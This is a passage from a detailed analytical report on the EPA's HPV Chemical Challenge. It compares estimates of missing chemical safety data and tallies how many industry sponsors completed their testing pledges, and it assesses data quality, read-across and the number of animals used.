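Roe and colleagues asked Dow and DuPont, the two companies that seemed to make the most chemicals in the sample, to check the scores. They first identified 25 chemicals for review, but the companies replied that they no longer made seven of them, and Dow said it made an eighth only on contract for another business. The companies reviewed the other 17 and agreed with EDF's overall score on 15.

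DuPont pointed to a published study that EDF had missed because none of the databases contained an abstract of it, and EDF accepted the correction. Dow agreed that its chemical failed on public data alone but objected to EDF ignoring the private studies in Dow's files. Dow also thought that another chemical, which had failed for lack of tests, should pass because it was so similar in structure to well-tested chemicals.

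The companies also compared their scores with EDF's category by category and agreed on 99 out of 108, or 104 after EDF set aside differences over private studies and similar chemicals. (Seventeen chemicals with six categories each would give 102 scores, and Roe and colleagues do not explain the extra six.) This is good evidence that EDF applied its rule accurately, but weaker evidence that its search was complete, since only two companies took part and they found one missed study among 17 chemicals. If EDF missed studies at that rate for all 100 chemicals, about six would have the wrong score.

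### EPA's count and the industry's

In April 1998 EPA published its own study, which covered the full HPV list instead of a sample. It counted the same six endpoints as the Challenge, including the two environmental ones. EPA found that 43% of the chemicals had no public data on any of the six, and only 7% had data on all of them. The other half had data on anywhere from one to five endpoints, according to EPA's later progress report.

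EPA's *Determining the Adequacy of Existing Data* (1999) reports that, for the Challenge, the agency shortened its list of about 3,000 chemicals, partly by removing those already in the OECD testing program. The 43% and 7% figures therefore describe a somewhat wider group than the chemicals EPA asked companies to sponsor.

EPA's results support EDF's guess that the chemicals outside its sample were less studied. In EDF's regulated group, more than nine chemicals in ten had at least an acute toxicity test, so fewer than one in ten could have had no test data. Across the full list, EPA found no test data for more than four in ten. EDF and EPA may have searched differently, but a difference that large suggests that EDF had picked the better-studied chemicals.

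CMA hired the consultants ICF Kaiser to do a third study, which it published in 1998. According to Applegate and Baer, CMA concluded from the results that full SIDS data existed for 47% of the chemicals, while others concluded that 91% lacked a full set of public data. Applegate and Baer cite David Roe, the general editor of *Toxic Ignorance*, for the second figure.

Full data existed for 47% of chemicals on one reading and 9% on the other, a gap too large to be a matter of emphasis. CMA may have counted data that existed anywhere, while Roe counted only complete sets that the public could obtain. That would reconcile the figures, but Applegate and Baer do not say whether it is the explanation. EPA thought the industry's results supported its own. It also asked for access to the study and used it to decide which tests to require in its first proposed rule for orphan chemicals, so it seems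 to have trusted the underlying data.

European researchers found a similar pattern. Applegate and Baer cite a 1999 study by Remi Allanou and others, who found a full basic set of public data for 14% of the European Union's high-volume chemicals, a partial set for 65% and nothing for 21%. The EU's threshold for high volume was about 2.2 million pounds a year, more than twice the American one, which may be one reason a smaller share of chemicals had no data than in the United States.

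### How the counting rule changes the answer

The table below sets out the American estimates with the rule behind each.

| Who counted | Which chemicals | What a chemical needed to pass | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC committee, 1984 | Chemicals above 1 million pounds a year, from a list of 12,860 | Minimal toxicity information | 78% |
| Roe and colleagues, 1997 | 100 of 486 regulated HPV chemicals | A public test in each of six health categories | 71% |
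| EPA, 1998 | The full HPV list, about 3,000 | Public data on six endpoints, including ecotoxicity and fate | 93% |
| CMA, 1998, by its own reading | HPV chemicals | Full SIDS data | 53% |
| CMA, 1998, by its critics' reading | HPV chemicals | Full SIDS data that the public could obtain | 91% |

In the Dow and DuPont check, counting private studies would have changed the result for one of the 17 chemicals, and read-across would have changed it for another. If the same proportions held across EDF's whole sample, each change would move about six chemicals from failing to passing, and the failure rate would fall from 71% to about 59%. This is more an illustration than an estimate, because with only two cases out of 17, the combined effect could plausibly be anywhere from one or two chemicals in a hundred to more than thirty. Other companies may also have had fuller or emptier files than Dow.

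Adding environmental endpoints can only raise the failure rate, because each chemical then needs data from more tests. *Toxic Ignorance* left them out because evaluating them would have tripled the work, and it warned that a chemical with all six health tests might still lack data on its toxicity to fish or how it breaks down. EPA included them, and also counted the less-studied chemicals that EDF's sample left out. Some mixture of these two differences explains the gap between EPA's 93% failure rate and EDF's 71%, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

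Neither EDF nor EPA had strict requirements for study quality. Because a chemical had to pass all six categories, even a few unsound studies would make a large difference. Suppose that one in ten of the category scores for EDF's 29 passing chemicals, at random, relied on an unsound study. The chance that all six scores for a chemical were sound would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, so only about 15 of the 29 would still pass. The NRC committee found that about three-quarters of published tests fell short, which suggests that one in ten is too low, although many chemicals had several tests in a category and could still pass it if one were unsound.

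The share of safety data that was missing is large by any count, from roughly half if an analyst accepts company files and read-across to more than 90% if the analyst requires public data for every endpoint. The lower figure is a defensible measure of what the industry didn't know, and the higher one of what nobody outside it could check.

### Untested, or only unpublished?

According to Denison, the industry argued that companies had the data all along and that the studies of the 1990s lacked the tools to find it. This argument conflates several situations. When a search of the public record finds no fertility test for a chemical, nobody may ever have run one. But a company may also have run one and kept the results private, or someone may have published a study that the databases missed. Sometimes a test on a closely related chemical would answer the question well enough.

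*Toxic Ignorance* did not always distinguish between chemicals that had not been tested and chemicals with no public test results. Roe and colleagues acknowledged that private studies undoubtedly existed, yet they wrote that reproductive tests "have not been conducted" on 53% of the chemicals, when their method could only show that they had found no public record of such tests. EDF was more careful in a 2003 status report, writing that most of the chemicals lacked sufficient data "as far as could be determined in the public record".

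The evidence that companies held back a lot of data is strong. By July 2004, sponsors in the Challenge had submitted summaries of about 11,600 existing studies, and EPA found that about 6,800 of them (59%) had not been public before the program began. EPA took this to mean that many sponsors had done significant work evaluating their chemicals before 1998 without telling the public.

This is a count of studies, though, and one well-studied chemical can account for dozens of them. The dispute depends on how many gaps the unpublished studies could fill. Sponsors offered them for only about a third of the gaps, by Denison's count, and EPA and EDF often questioned their quality. The industry's own study also counts against the claim, because it found full data for 47% of the chemicals, leaving 53% without.

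Denison also thought it inconsistent for the industry to say that it already had extensive data while projecting very high testing costs that assumed no data existed. The industry's 1998 cost estimate for the Challenge fits that pattern, though a trade body might budget for the worst case before anyone had searched the files.

EDF's main reply was that private data should not count even where it exists. Roe and colleagues argued that outsiders can't evaluate a study they can't see, and that relying on such studies asks the public to take chemical safety on faith. Applegate and Baer likewise wrote that for most purposes "secret data might as well not exist." The NRC committee's findings on quality add a practical reason for doubt. If most published tests fell short of the standard protocols, there is little reason to assume that unpublished ones did better.

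This argument is hard to answer on public assurance, because the companies wanted people to believe that their chemicals were safe and nobody could check the evidence. It is less persuasive on harm, because a manufacturer that kept a study to itself could still act on it by changing a process, protecting its workers or warning its customers. Since 1977, companies had also sent EPA more than 10,000 of the substantial-risk reports that TSCA requires. If companies obeyed the law, the studies still in their files would mostly have shown nothing alarming. It's hard to know how consistently they obeyed it, but in 1999 EPA promised to limit penalties for old studies, which suggests that it expected to learn of some that companies should have reported earlier.

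A company's private study was also unavailable to others who needed the data, such as a second company making the same chemical, a factory that bought it, or a doctor treating an exposed worker. In a later court filing, a witness for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) said that companies had kept the identities of hundreds of HPV chemicals secret by claiming them as confidential business information. Nobody outside EPA and the companies could search the literature for those chemicals, and groups like EDF could not include them in a sample.

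### Chemicals that became high-volume later

When EPA later checked the public data on chemicals that had become high-volume after 1990, and so were not on the Challenge list, it found larger gaps. Denison reported the results in 2007:

- EPA looked at 235 chemicals that companies made at high volume in both 1998 and 2002 but not in 1990. It found no public data on any of the six endpoints for 49% of them, and data on all six for only 2%, or about five chemicals.
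- Among 286 chemicals that reached high volume only in 2002, 58% had no public data at all.

EPA's comparable figures for the original list in 1998 were 43% and 7%. The newer chemicals had less public data even though online databases had improved, so poor search tools are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap may be partly due to newer chemicals having been sold in large volumes for less time, which would fit the fact that the most recent group did worst. But the group of 235 had been high-volume since at least 1998, and anyone in the industry who followed the Challenge knew by then which tests EPA wanted.

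When EPA set out the program in 2000, it expected that testing new HPV chemicals would become routine over time. But Denison concluded that, outside the Challenge and the occasional test rule, companies were developing little or no hazard data on high-volume chemicals, "or at least yielding publicly available data". EPA had again searched only the public record, so some of these companies may have tested their chemicals and kept the results private, as many had done before 1998. If so, the Challenge had persuaded them to publish data on the chemicals on its list without changing what they did with the rest.

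## How many of the pledges were kept

Sponsors had promised complete public screening data by the end of 2004. By July 2007, they had finished the work for 51% of the chemicals they had sponsored. Denison made this count for EDF's report card, mainly from documents on EPA's website. Officials, companies and EDF also used other percentages, ranging from 40% to 97%. Most were calculated correctly, but they compared different groups of chemicals with different totals.

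### Which chemicals companies could sponsor

The original list had 2,782 chemicals. By July 2007 EPA had exempted or removed 425 of them. Companies no longer made 327 of these in high volumes, and EPA had listed another 53, all polymers or inorganic substances, by mistake. The other 45 were nearly all natural products such as sugars and fatty acids, and the SIDS tests would have added nothing to what scientists knew about their hazards. OECD governments were handling a further 193 chemicals themselves. That left 2,164 chemicals for the industry. Companies sponsored 1,899 of them, or 88%. The other 265, known as orphans, had no sponsor.

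The share had been only 78% in January 2004, when *Orphan Chemicals in the HPV Challenge* (Denison 2004) counted 1,916 sponsored chemicals and 532 without a sponsor. It rose by almost ten points over the next three and a half years, even though the number of sponsored chemicals fell by 17. All of the improvement came from a smaller total, as EPA took another 271 chemicals off the list, mostly because their production had dropped.

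EPA had good reason to remove them. It generally dropped a chemical if total production stayed under 1 million pounds in two consecutive reporting rounds, and Denison had already estimated that half of the 532 no longer qualified. To sort out the rest, he wrote to the chief executives of 202 companies that had reported making or importing an unsponsored chemical. The 110 that answered gave reasons for 249 combinations of company and chemical. He accepted 71 of the reasons and rejected 131. He concluded that between 156 and 259 chemicals were true orphans, for a real sponsorship rate of 88% to 92%. The 2007 rate was at the bottom of that range. But a chemical removed because its production fell still has any data gaps it had before, and its production may rise again.

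Companies that make chemicals from coal and coke-oven by-products were especially prominent among the holdouts, and many of their products are among the chemicals made in the largest amounts. Large participating companies also left some chemicals unsponsored. Acetaldehyde still had no sponsor in 2007, although Celanese, Eastman and Dow had all reported making or importing it in 2002. In its 2004 progress report, EPA had credited Eastman with helping to sponsor 204 chemicals and Dow with helping to sponsor 124.

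### What the sponsors delivered

Sponsors were expected to make an initial and a final submission for their chemicals. By July 2007, they had made initial submissions for 1,515 (80%) of the 1,899 sponsored chemicals and final submissions for 959 (51%). That left 556 chemicals with only an initial submission and 384 with none.

Denison defined "finished" generously. He counted a chemical if its sponsor had indicated anywhere, even in the first plan, that it considered the data complete. In some cases EPA had not yet received or posted the final documents. By this definition, sponsors had finished 704 chemicals, and EPA had only begun to check their claims. For the other 255, OECD member countries had agreed on an assessment of the data, so governments had accepted finished work on about 13% of the sponsored chemicals.

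### Four percentages from one set of records

The July 2007 counts support at least four different success rates.

| Rate | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,899 of 2,164 | Chemicals that companies sponsored, out of those open to them |
| 51% | 959 of 1,899 | Chemicals that companies finished, out of those they sponsored |
| 44% | 959 of 2,164 | Chemicals that companies finished, out of those open to them |
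| 34% | 959 of 2,782 | Chemicals that companies finished, out of the original list |

The 51% rate best measures whether companies kept their pledges, because it leaves out chemicals that nobody had pledged to cover. The 44% rate is more useful for judging how much of the job a voluntary program got done, since chemicals without a sponsor have no new data either. The 34% rate understates how well the industry did, because its total includes chemicals that companies had stopped making in large amounts and chemicals that governments were handling.

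The industry and EPA usually reported the number of sponsored chemicals. Walls's total of 2,222, for example, was the figure EPA had published in 2004. Dividing it by the roughly 2,800 chemicals on the list gives 79%, which overstates the share of the list that was sponsored, because the total includes chemicals that were never on it. By July 2007 there were 373 of these, and 272 of them weren't high-volume chemicals. Companies had typically sponsored them as members of categories, to help fill gaps for related chemicals.

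According to Denison, ACC repeatedly claimed that the Challenge had already provided complete data for more than 2,200 chemicals. He counted finished data sets for 1,195, of which 959 were on the list and 236 were not. By his count, ACC's claim was about 1,000 chemicals too high. ACC seems to have treated every pledge as a finished data set.

A chart in EDF's report card shows final data sets for 40% of the original list, not 34%. The chart includes the chemicals that OECD governments were handling, and the difference can be worked out from other numbers in the report. Denison counted 387 chemicals on the OECD route with no initial submission, and industry had sponsored 353 of those. The remaining 34 must be among the 193 that governments were handling. If governments had finished the other 159, the total would rise from 959 to 1,118, which is 40% of 2,782.

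In the press release issued with the report card, EDF said that "fewer than half (47%)" of the final data sets had arrived. It did not explain the calculation, but dividing the same 1,118 chemicals by the 2,357 that remained after EPA's removals gives 47%. That total includes the 265 orphans, which no company had sponsored. Without them, the share would have been slightly more than half.

The report card also contains a smaller error in the other direction. Denison wrote that 10% of the chemicals eligible for sponsorship were orphans, but the 265 orphans were 12% of the 2,164 eligible chemicals and 10% of the original list.

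### Sponsors who reported to EPA and sponsors who went through the OECD

Direct sponsors and those on the OECD route fell behind at different points.

| | Direct to EPA | Through the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals sponsored | 1,165 | 734 |
| Initial submission made | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) |
| Final submission made | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) |

Direct sponsors almost always delivered a plan, but they had not followed it with finished data for 505 chemicals. On the OECD route, most of the chemicals without finished data had not reached the first milestone. Of the 381 that had reached it, 330 (87%) had finished data, compared with 55% of the directly sponsored chemicals that had a plan.

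However, the milestones are not equivalent. A direct sponsor's initial submission is a plan, which it can write before doing any tests. For most OECD chemicals, Denison had to use the draft assessment instead, which a company writes only after filling the data gaps. A company halfway through its testing would therefore be counted as having submitted something on the direct route but nothing on the OECD route. The final milestone was also harder to reach through the OECD, where member countries had to agree to the assessment, while a direct sponsor only had to declare its data complete.

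Companies on the OECD route also had less control over timing, because a government had to review their drafts before the other countries saw them. The 9-point gap in final submissions is therefore weak evidence that they tried less hard. But they had chosen that route, and EPA had told them from the start that the 2004 deadline applied to them too.

The initial submissions probably also explain the most favorable figure given, Gulliford's 97 percent in August 2006. A year later, 97 percent of direct chemicals had at least an initial submission, compared with 80 percent of chemicals across both routes. If Gulliford was describing the direct route, his figure was accurate, but it included plans as well as finished data and left out more than a third of the sponsored chemicals.

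### When the delay set in

Companies chose a year from 1999 to 2003 to submit a test plan. EPA asked sponsors to submit plans for whole categories of chemicals in 2000 or 2001, so that they would still have time to run more tests if a category proved invalid.

Progress was slow at first. EPA's *Status Report on the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge Program* (2001) counted 55 test plans covering 383 chemicals in October 2001, three years after the launch. Companies had sponsored 2,155 chemicals by then, but nearly 700 of those were going through the OECD, which did not require a plan. The 383 chemicals were about a quarter of the rest, and a single plan for petroleum gases covered 161 of them.

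By the end of 2002 the program was clearly behind. *Facing the Challenge* (Denison and Florini 2003) found plans for 951 of the 1,660 chemicals that companies had pledged directly to EPA. Plans were late for nearly 400 others, and more than a year late for over 100 of those. The report also found that sponsors had filed more than 90% of the plans in or before the year they had promised, but this figure counts only plans that had been filed. If the late chemicals are added to the 951, roughly three in ten of the chemicals due by then had no plan.

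Performance varied a lot between companies. None of the 35 chemicals BASF had pledged directly was more than a year overdue, while all ten of Aztec Peroxides' chemicals were. Denison and Florini also found that hundreds of sponsors had put off starting work. Sponsors had covered 951 chemicals in the first four years of the program and now had one year to cover the other 709.

They did not quite manage it, but the position was much better by July 2004, when EPA counted plans for 1,266 of 1,371 directly sponsored chemicals, or 92%. Part of the improvement came from companies switching to the OECD route. Since the end of 2002, the number of chemicals pledged directly to EPA had fallen by 289, while the number going only through the OECD had risen by about as many, from 555 to 851. These changes are approximate because EDF and EPA may have sorted some chemicals differently. The 1,266 chemicals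 with plans were only 76% of the 1,660 that sponsors had originally pledged to EPA. Denison and Florini had warned about this shift in early 2003, when they found that more than 230 sponsors had moved to the OECD route in a year. They expected it to slow the program and remove the public's chance to comment on plans.

The OECD route was slow. By July 2004, five months before the deadline, only 229 of its 974 chemicals (24%) had been through an OECD meeting. The 974 include 123 that companies had also sponsored directly. Late starts were not the only reason for the delay, since only 68 of the 187 chemicals that EPA listed under 1999 or 2000 (36%) had been through a meeting. By 2007, the OECD had approved assessments for 246 of the 734 chemicals from the original list that industry had sponsored on that route (34%). The 24% and 34% aren't strictly comparable, because EPA's 2004 total also included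 chemicals from outside the list, but progress was clearly far slower than the Challenge required.

Direct sponsors' delays mostly came later, between the plan and the finished data. Laboratory work can explain only some of the delay, since sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than a tenth of the data points, although one unfinished test could hold up a whole category. EPA also contributed to it. Sponsors were supposed to consider the agency's comments before going ahead, but by March 2005 it had reviewed only eight of the 61 most recent plans whose comment period had ended. Its additional guidance on writing final category reports reached sponsors in July 2005, more than six months after those reports were due.

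EPA had commented on more than 90% of the plans by July 2007, so most direct sponsors were no longer waiting for the agency's comments. Direct sponsors still had not submitted plans for 31 chemicals, more than three and a half years after the deadline.

### The industry's extension to newer chemicals

Production figures for 2002 showed that 735 chemicals had become high-volume since 1990. By mid-2004, companies had sponsored 112 of these through the Challenge, though it did not require this. EPA, EDF and ACC then agreed on a list of 574 that no existing program covered. The industry took up this list in its Extended HPV Program of March 2005.

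EDF generally welcomed the announcement, particularly the request for use and exposure information. But it worried that sponsors might be able to skip tests by claiming that exposure was low, which outsiders could not verify and which could stop being true if a chemical's uses changed. It was also concerned that the industry had not guaranteed that EPA and the public could review a sponsor's plans before the sponsor began work.

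Companies had until December 2005 to volunteer. They sponsored 231 of the 574 chemicals, or 40%, less than half the rate for the original list. When Denison checked in July 2007, no data from the program were public yet, but sponsors still had time because the schedule ran from 2006 to 2010.

The lower rate may be partly due to weaker legal pressure. The Challenge came with the threat of test rules, while the industry set up the extension itself, with little EPA involvement. But companies also had only nine months to volunteer for the extension, compared with more than a year for the Challenge, and by 2005 many were still behind on their earlier pledges. It's hard to separate these explanations with only two programs to compare.

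Some companies eventually sent data to EPA under the extension. Bishop and colleagues report that many global manufacturers then turned their attention to REACH, the European Union's 2007 chemicals regulation, which requires safety data as a condition of sale. The companies hoped the data they produced for Europe would also satisfy the United States.

### Who kept the count

EPA had promised in 2000 that the public would be able to follow each chemical's progress online. The industry had agreed to track companies' commitments and set up a website, the US HPV Chemical Tracking System, but according to Denison, it abandoned the site after some early efforts. EPA kept a table of commitments, but the table was laborious to update, and outsiders could not easily sort or search it. EPA also published status reports in 2001 and 2004.

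EDF then built a spreadsheet that anyone could download, listing every chemical and sponsor along with the plans, revisions and comments. It updated the spreadsheet 17 times in three years, so nearly every count of finished data sets comes from EDF, a critic of the industry's performance. Its counts seem reliable because they rest on documents that EPA posted and agree with the agency's own figures where the two overlap. EDF counted 2,215 sponsored chemicals at the end of 2002, and EPA counted 2,222 in mid-2004. Denison's rule for deciding when a chemical was finished also favored the sponsors.

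Without an official count, ACC could more easily claim that the work was complete, because checking would have meant going through hundreds of submissions. In 2005 the industry promised to track the Extended program until all the work was done. But in July 2007 Denison found that ACC's page still gave the number of sponsored chemicals as of May 12, 2006.

Official information after 2007 is sparse. A May 2009 copy of EPA's chemical-by-chemical list still has a revision date of January 2006. EPA's web page *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*, updated in April 2026, has no figures for the program later than June 2007. Those figures cover only sponsorship, with about 1,400 chemicals sponsored directly and more than 860 through international efforts.

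Bishop and colleagues made the most recent detailed count, finding 428 test plans covering 1,420 chemicals in January 2010. That is about 51% of the roughly 2,800 chemicals on the original list, but it differs from Denison's 51% because it counts chemicals covered by test plans, which are initial submissions, and probably includes some from outside the list. Sponsors had already submitted more than 400 plans by July 2007, so few new ones arrived between then and January 2010.

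Companies kept working after Denison's count, and Bishop and colleagues found that EPA was still posting material from the program in May 2012. However, EPA does not appear to have published a final tally of finished data sets. By the sponsors' own declarations, companies eventually kept at least 51% of their pledges, but there seems to be no public record of how many more they kept.

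## How good the submitted data was

A sponsor could finish its work for the Challenge without running any new tests if it covered every endpoint in some other way. Companies proposed few new tests, so the quality of the data the public received depended mostly on old studies and estimates, and on how closely anyone checked them. EPA and EDF read most of the first plans and usually asked for more. Sponsors could refuse, and they turned down about half of the extra animal tests that EPA wanted.

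### Ways to fill an endpoint

A sponsor had five main ways to supply a piece of data:

- It could cite a published study, usually from a journal or reference work.
- It could summarise an unpublished study from a company's files.
- It could use a computer estimate. ECOSAR, an EPA program, predicts how toxic a chemical is to fish, water fleas and algae from its molecular structure.
- It could use read-across from a related chemical.
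- It could run a new test.

A sponsor could also argue that a test made no sense. For example, a regulator learns little from testing a chemical on fish if the chemical hardly dissolves in water.

### How EPA judged an old study

EPA told sponsors in its February 1999 guidance that they could submit old or new data, as long as it was adequate and open to public review. Each study had to pass two checks.

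The sponsor first had to check that it could report a study's basic details, including, for a toxicity study, the purity of the substance, the species, the number of animals and the dose in each group, the length of exposure, the control group and the statistics. With a few exceptions, a study that lacked any of these failed, and the sponsor had to treat the endpoint as a data gap. EPA then wanted a case-by-case judgement of whether each remaining study answered the question behind the endpoint. An adequate repeated-dose study would report body weights, blood tests and microscopic examinations of the organs, among other things.

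EPA printed examples of good and bad summaries. One unacceptable example described a 1962 study of male rats in groups of five and reported a lethal dose of 700 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, without listing the doses tested or how many rats died at each. An acceptable example reported that no male rats died at 1,000 or 3,000 milligrams per kilogram and that four out of five died at 5,000. It also described the rats' symptoms and put the lethal dose for males at 4,550. A toxicologist could use the deaths at each dose to check that estimate, but could not check the 1962 figure.

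The guidance also allowed several flawed studies to satisfy an endpoint together if, for instance, they all found damage to the same organ at about the same dose. Toxicologists call this a weight-of-evidence argument. Sponsors could also skip a fertility test if they had a study of birth defects and a 90-day study showing no harm to the reproductive organs.

Sponsors were the first to apply these rules, since EPA wrote the guidance mainly for them. Denison thought they had generally followed the accepted test methods and formats. He worried more about whether the evidence they chose was good enough.

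### Two counts of where the data came from

EPA counted the sources of the data in its 2004 progress report, and Bishop and colleagues counted them again in 2012 to answer a narrower question. Denison gives the breakdown behind EPA's figures.

| Source of the data | EPA's count, 2004 | Bishop and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing studies of the chemical | 50–60% | 27% |
| Read-across | 30–40%, together with computer estimates | 55% |
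| Non-animal methods | Not listed separately | 1.2% |
| Arguments that no test was needed | Not listed separately | About 10% |
| New tests | Fewer than 10% | 6.6%, animal tests only |

The two counts differ mainly because they cover different endpoints. EPA counted all of the roughly 20 items in the data set, including properties such as melting point and solubility. Sponsors can often look up such properties in a standard handbook, which raises the share of existing data. Bishop and colleagues counted only the six endpoints that might require tests on mammals or fish. These tests are expensive and laborious, and sponsors relied on read-across for more than half of them.

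The counts also describe different stages. EPA's figures cover what sponsors proposed in the plans it had received by 2004. Bishop and colleagues used the latest version of each plan as of January 2010, after EPA had commented on nearly all of them. But these counts and an earlier one by Denison and Florini all show that sponsors ran few new tests. Denison and Florini found that the first 142 plans proposed new tests on rats or mice for 3.5% of the health data and new fish tests for 6.7% of the ecological data.

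The latest plans called for 349 animal tests for 1,420 chemicals, or about one test for every four chemicals. Denison calculated that $500 million, the industry's cost estimate, would have paid for a complete set of new tests on 2,000 chemicals.

### Categories and read-across

Only 125 of the 428 plans that Bishop and colleagues reviewed were for categories of related chemicals, but those plans covered 1,117 of the 1,420 chemicals, or 79%. A sponsor might order the chemicals in a category by molecular size, test a few, and estimate the results for those in between. This works if toxicity changes smoothly with size, but a chemical that behaves differently from its neighbours will be missed unless someone tests it.

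The American Petroleum Institute's testing group initially proposed a separate set of animal tests for each of four petroleum gases: ethane, propane, butane and isobutane. Animal-protection groups objected. The gases explode at concentrations below those that affect health, and they harm people mainly by displacing oxygen. After EPA also commented, the testing group dropped most of the tests but still ran one combined test on each gas. According to Bishop and colleagues, the results showed no health effects or very minor ones. The testing group could use all four results, including isobutane's, for a category of 161 chemicals.

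New tests occasionally gave a chance to check a prediction. The sponsor of the fuel oils category already had fish data on similar products and knew how such oils harm fish. It ran two more fish tests anyway, using 120 fish, and the results fell within the range it had already reported. Bishop and colleagues present this as a waste of fish, though it is also a small success for read-across. But they chose their examples to show that tests had been unnecessary, so the examples can't show how often read-across was wrong. Measuring that would take a systematic comparison of predictions with later tests, which neither they nor Denison report.

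Reviewers also disagreed about how broad a category should be. EDF often found sponsors' categories too broad or poorly justified. Bishop and colleagues thought sponsors had missed chances to form larger ones. They said, for example, that General Electric could have grouped *p*-cumylphenol with similar phenols instead of assessing it by itself.

### What the reviewers found

By mid-2004, according to EPA, EDF had commented on 89% of the plans and two animal-protection groups on 62%, while everyone else outside the agency had commented on fewer than 3%. Outside checking therefore depended on EDF, which tended to ask for more testing, and on the animal-protection groups, which wanted less testing.

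Denison counted 404 initial submissions that EPA, EDF or both had reviewed by July 2007. For 336 of them (83%), at least one reviewer said that the sponsor clearly needed to do more testing, or might need to because the information was incomplete. Many of the requests about incomplete information were probably for a better summary, not a new experiment, so the 83% doesn't measure how many submissions relied on bad science.

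EDF had more reason than EPA to find fault, but its strictness doesn't explain the result. Taken separately, the two reviewers' rates were 78% (304 of 388 submissions) and 55% (206 of 373). By either figure, EPA wanted more from over half of the sponsors whose plans it read, while publicly calling the program a success. (The counts don't quite fit together, because 388 and 373 reviews with 344 in common should make 417 submissions, not 404. Correcting for this still gives 83%.)

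EPA and EDF agreed less than one might expect. Both wanted more for 163 of the 344 submissions they had both read (47%). If they had judged independently at their separate rates, both would have wanted more for about 43%. They also often differed on categories: at least one disagreed with the sponsor's justification for 59 of 130 (45%), but both did so for only 17 of the 101 they had both reviewed. They may have been looking for different faults, or what counted as "adequate" may have depended a good deal on the reviewer. Either way, a second reviewer caught many problems that the first had not raised.

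The average grade from EDF's two toxicologists, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, fell over time:

| Year of EDF's comments | Average grade |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.4 |
| 2002 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 2.4 |
| 2004 | 2.4 |
| 2005 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 1.8 |

Sponsors that already had good data may have gone first, leaving the poorly studied chemicals until the end. Late sponsors may also have hurried. The graders may have become stricter, and nobody else repeated their work to check. The 2006 average probably covers far fewer plans than the early averages, because most sponsors had submitted their plans by mid-2004.

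Quality differed greatly between companies from the beginning. By the end of 2002, Denison and Florini had given DuPont an average of 4.0 for seven submissions, Eastman 1.2 for five, and Dow zero for two.

These grades and requests all concern first drafts. EPA commented on 413 plans by January 2010, and sponsors revised 330 of them. Denison thought the revisions had addressed many of the concerns, but he had no systematic way to check.

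### What EPA could get by asking

Bishop and colleagues provide the best evidence on how sponsors responded to EPA because they followed each proposed animal test from the original plan through EPA's comments to the latest revision. Sponsors originally proposed 334 animal tests. EPA accepted 223, called 49 unnecessary, and suggested replacing 62 with tests that used fewer animals or none. It also asked for 154 tests that sponsors had not proposed.

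| What EPA asked for | Tests | Sponsors complied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop an unnecessary test | 49 | 37 | 76% |
| Switch to a test with fewer or no animals | 62 | 41 | 66% |
| Run an additional test | 154 | 75 | 49% |

Sponsors followed EPA's advice most often when it would save them work and least often when it would add work, as one would expect if cost mattered to them. But they still ran 12 of the 49 tests that EPA had said weren't needed, including five on fish and three combined tests that used 1,740 animals. Bishop and colleagues suggest that some sponsors had reasons for testing unrelated to the Challenge.

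Sponsors refused tests that use many animals about as often as tests that use few. They declined 46 of the 90 combined tests EPA requested, which use about 580 animals each, and 29 of the 58 fish tests, which use about 60 each. Sometimes they had a reasonable alternative. For example, EPA wanted a new developmental test, using more than 1,000 animals, for a group of flavour and fragrance chemicals related to compounds in fruit and vegetables. The sponsors instead sent a fuller analysis of a 1986 hamster study that they had already cited.

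The 49% may also be too high. Where a sponsor had not posted a revised plan, Bishop and colleagues treated EPA's recommendations as the final version. Sponsors may therefore never have responded to EPA's requests for some of the 75 tests counted as agreed to.

EPA also rejected many of the sponsors' reasons for not testing:

- It turned down 33 of 74 claims that a chemical was a closed system intermediate, which would have exempted it from some of the tests.
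- It turned down 34 of 76 weight-of-evidence arguments.
- It turned down 11 of the 29 cases in which a sponsor offered an ECOSAR estimate without test data on a similar chemical.

Bishop and colleagues saw this as EPA returning to the checklist approach it had told sponsors to avoid, and said the agency often gave no specific reason for refusing the exemption for intermediates. But the same numbers are consistent with Denison's view that sponsors applied the alternatives too broadly. Deciding between these readings would require reviewing the rejected claims one at a time.

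EPA's instructions contributed to some of the confusion. Its February 1999 guidance gave more weight to tests for genetic damage in live animals than to tests on cells. Eight months later, in the animal-welfare letter, EPA told sponsors to prefer tests on cells. Sponsors proposed 29 live-animal tests for chromosome damage, and only six gave the justification EPA required.

### How many animals the program spared

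Bishop and colleagues estimated that the Challenge used about 127,000 animals, 96% fewer than the 3.5 million it could have used. All four authors worked for PETA, which had campaigned for the conditions they were evaluating. They worked from public documents, so others can check their counts, but the 96% figure depends on using 3.5 million as the baseline.

The 3.5 million figure assumes that sponsors would have run a full set of separate tests on all 1,420 chemicals, at up to 2,480 mammals each. With the combined tests EPA recommended, the total would have been about 994,000 and the reduction 87%. Both totals assume that no usable data existed for any chemical and that nobody used read-across. EPA had expected sponsors from the start to look for existing studies and group related chemicals, so the October 1999 conditions account for only part of the reduction. The 127,000 figure is also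 an estimate, which Bishop and colleagues calculated by multiplying the number of planned tests by the typical number of animals in each.

Even so, the saving in animals was large, and most of it came from read-across and existing studies. Methods without animals covered only about 1% of the endpoints. EPA's review had little net effect on the total. Its advice to drop or replace tests would have saved nearly 36,000 animals, but the 154 tests it wanted added would have used about 57,000. Following all of EPA's advice would therefore have used about 21,000 more animals than sponsors first proposed. Sponsors declined 79 tests, which spared about 28,500 animals but left EPA without the results.

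### Two chemicals

A count of endpoints would give butyllithium, which EPA agreed was too reactive for any of the tests, the same score as a chemical with a full set of experiments. That seems right, because a chemical that destroys tissue on contact is clearly dangerous, and an exact lethal dose would add little. For unstable chemicals, EPA's guidance directed sponsors to consider the breakdown products.

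Benzene phosphinic acid was harder to judge. A coalition of its makers proposed no further tests on mammals because forcing the chemical into animals' stomachs had caused bleeding, dead tissue and sometimes perforation of the gut. The coalition thought it was well established that the chemical's corrosiveness caused this harm. EPA disagreed in May 2004, citing a 1981 study in which animals had eaten the chemical in their food for 14 days, apparently without distress at lower doses. It recommended a combined test of repeated-dose, reproductive and developmental toxicity.

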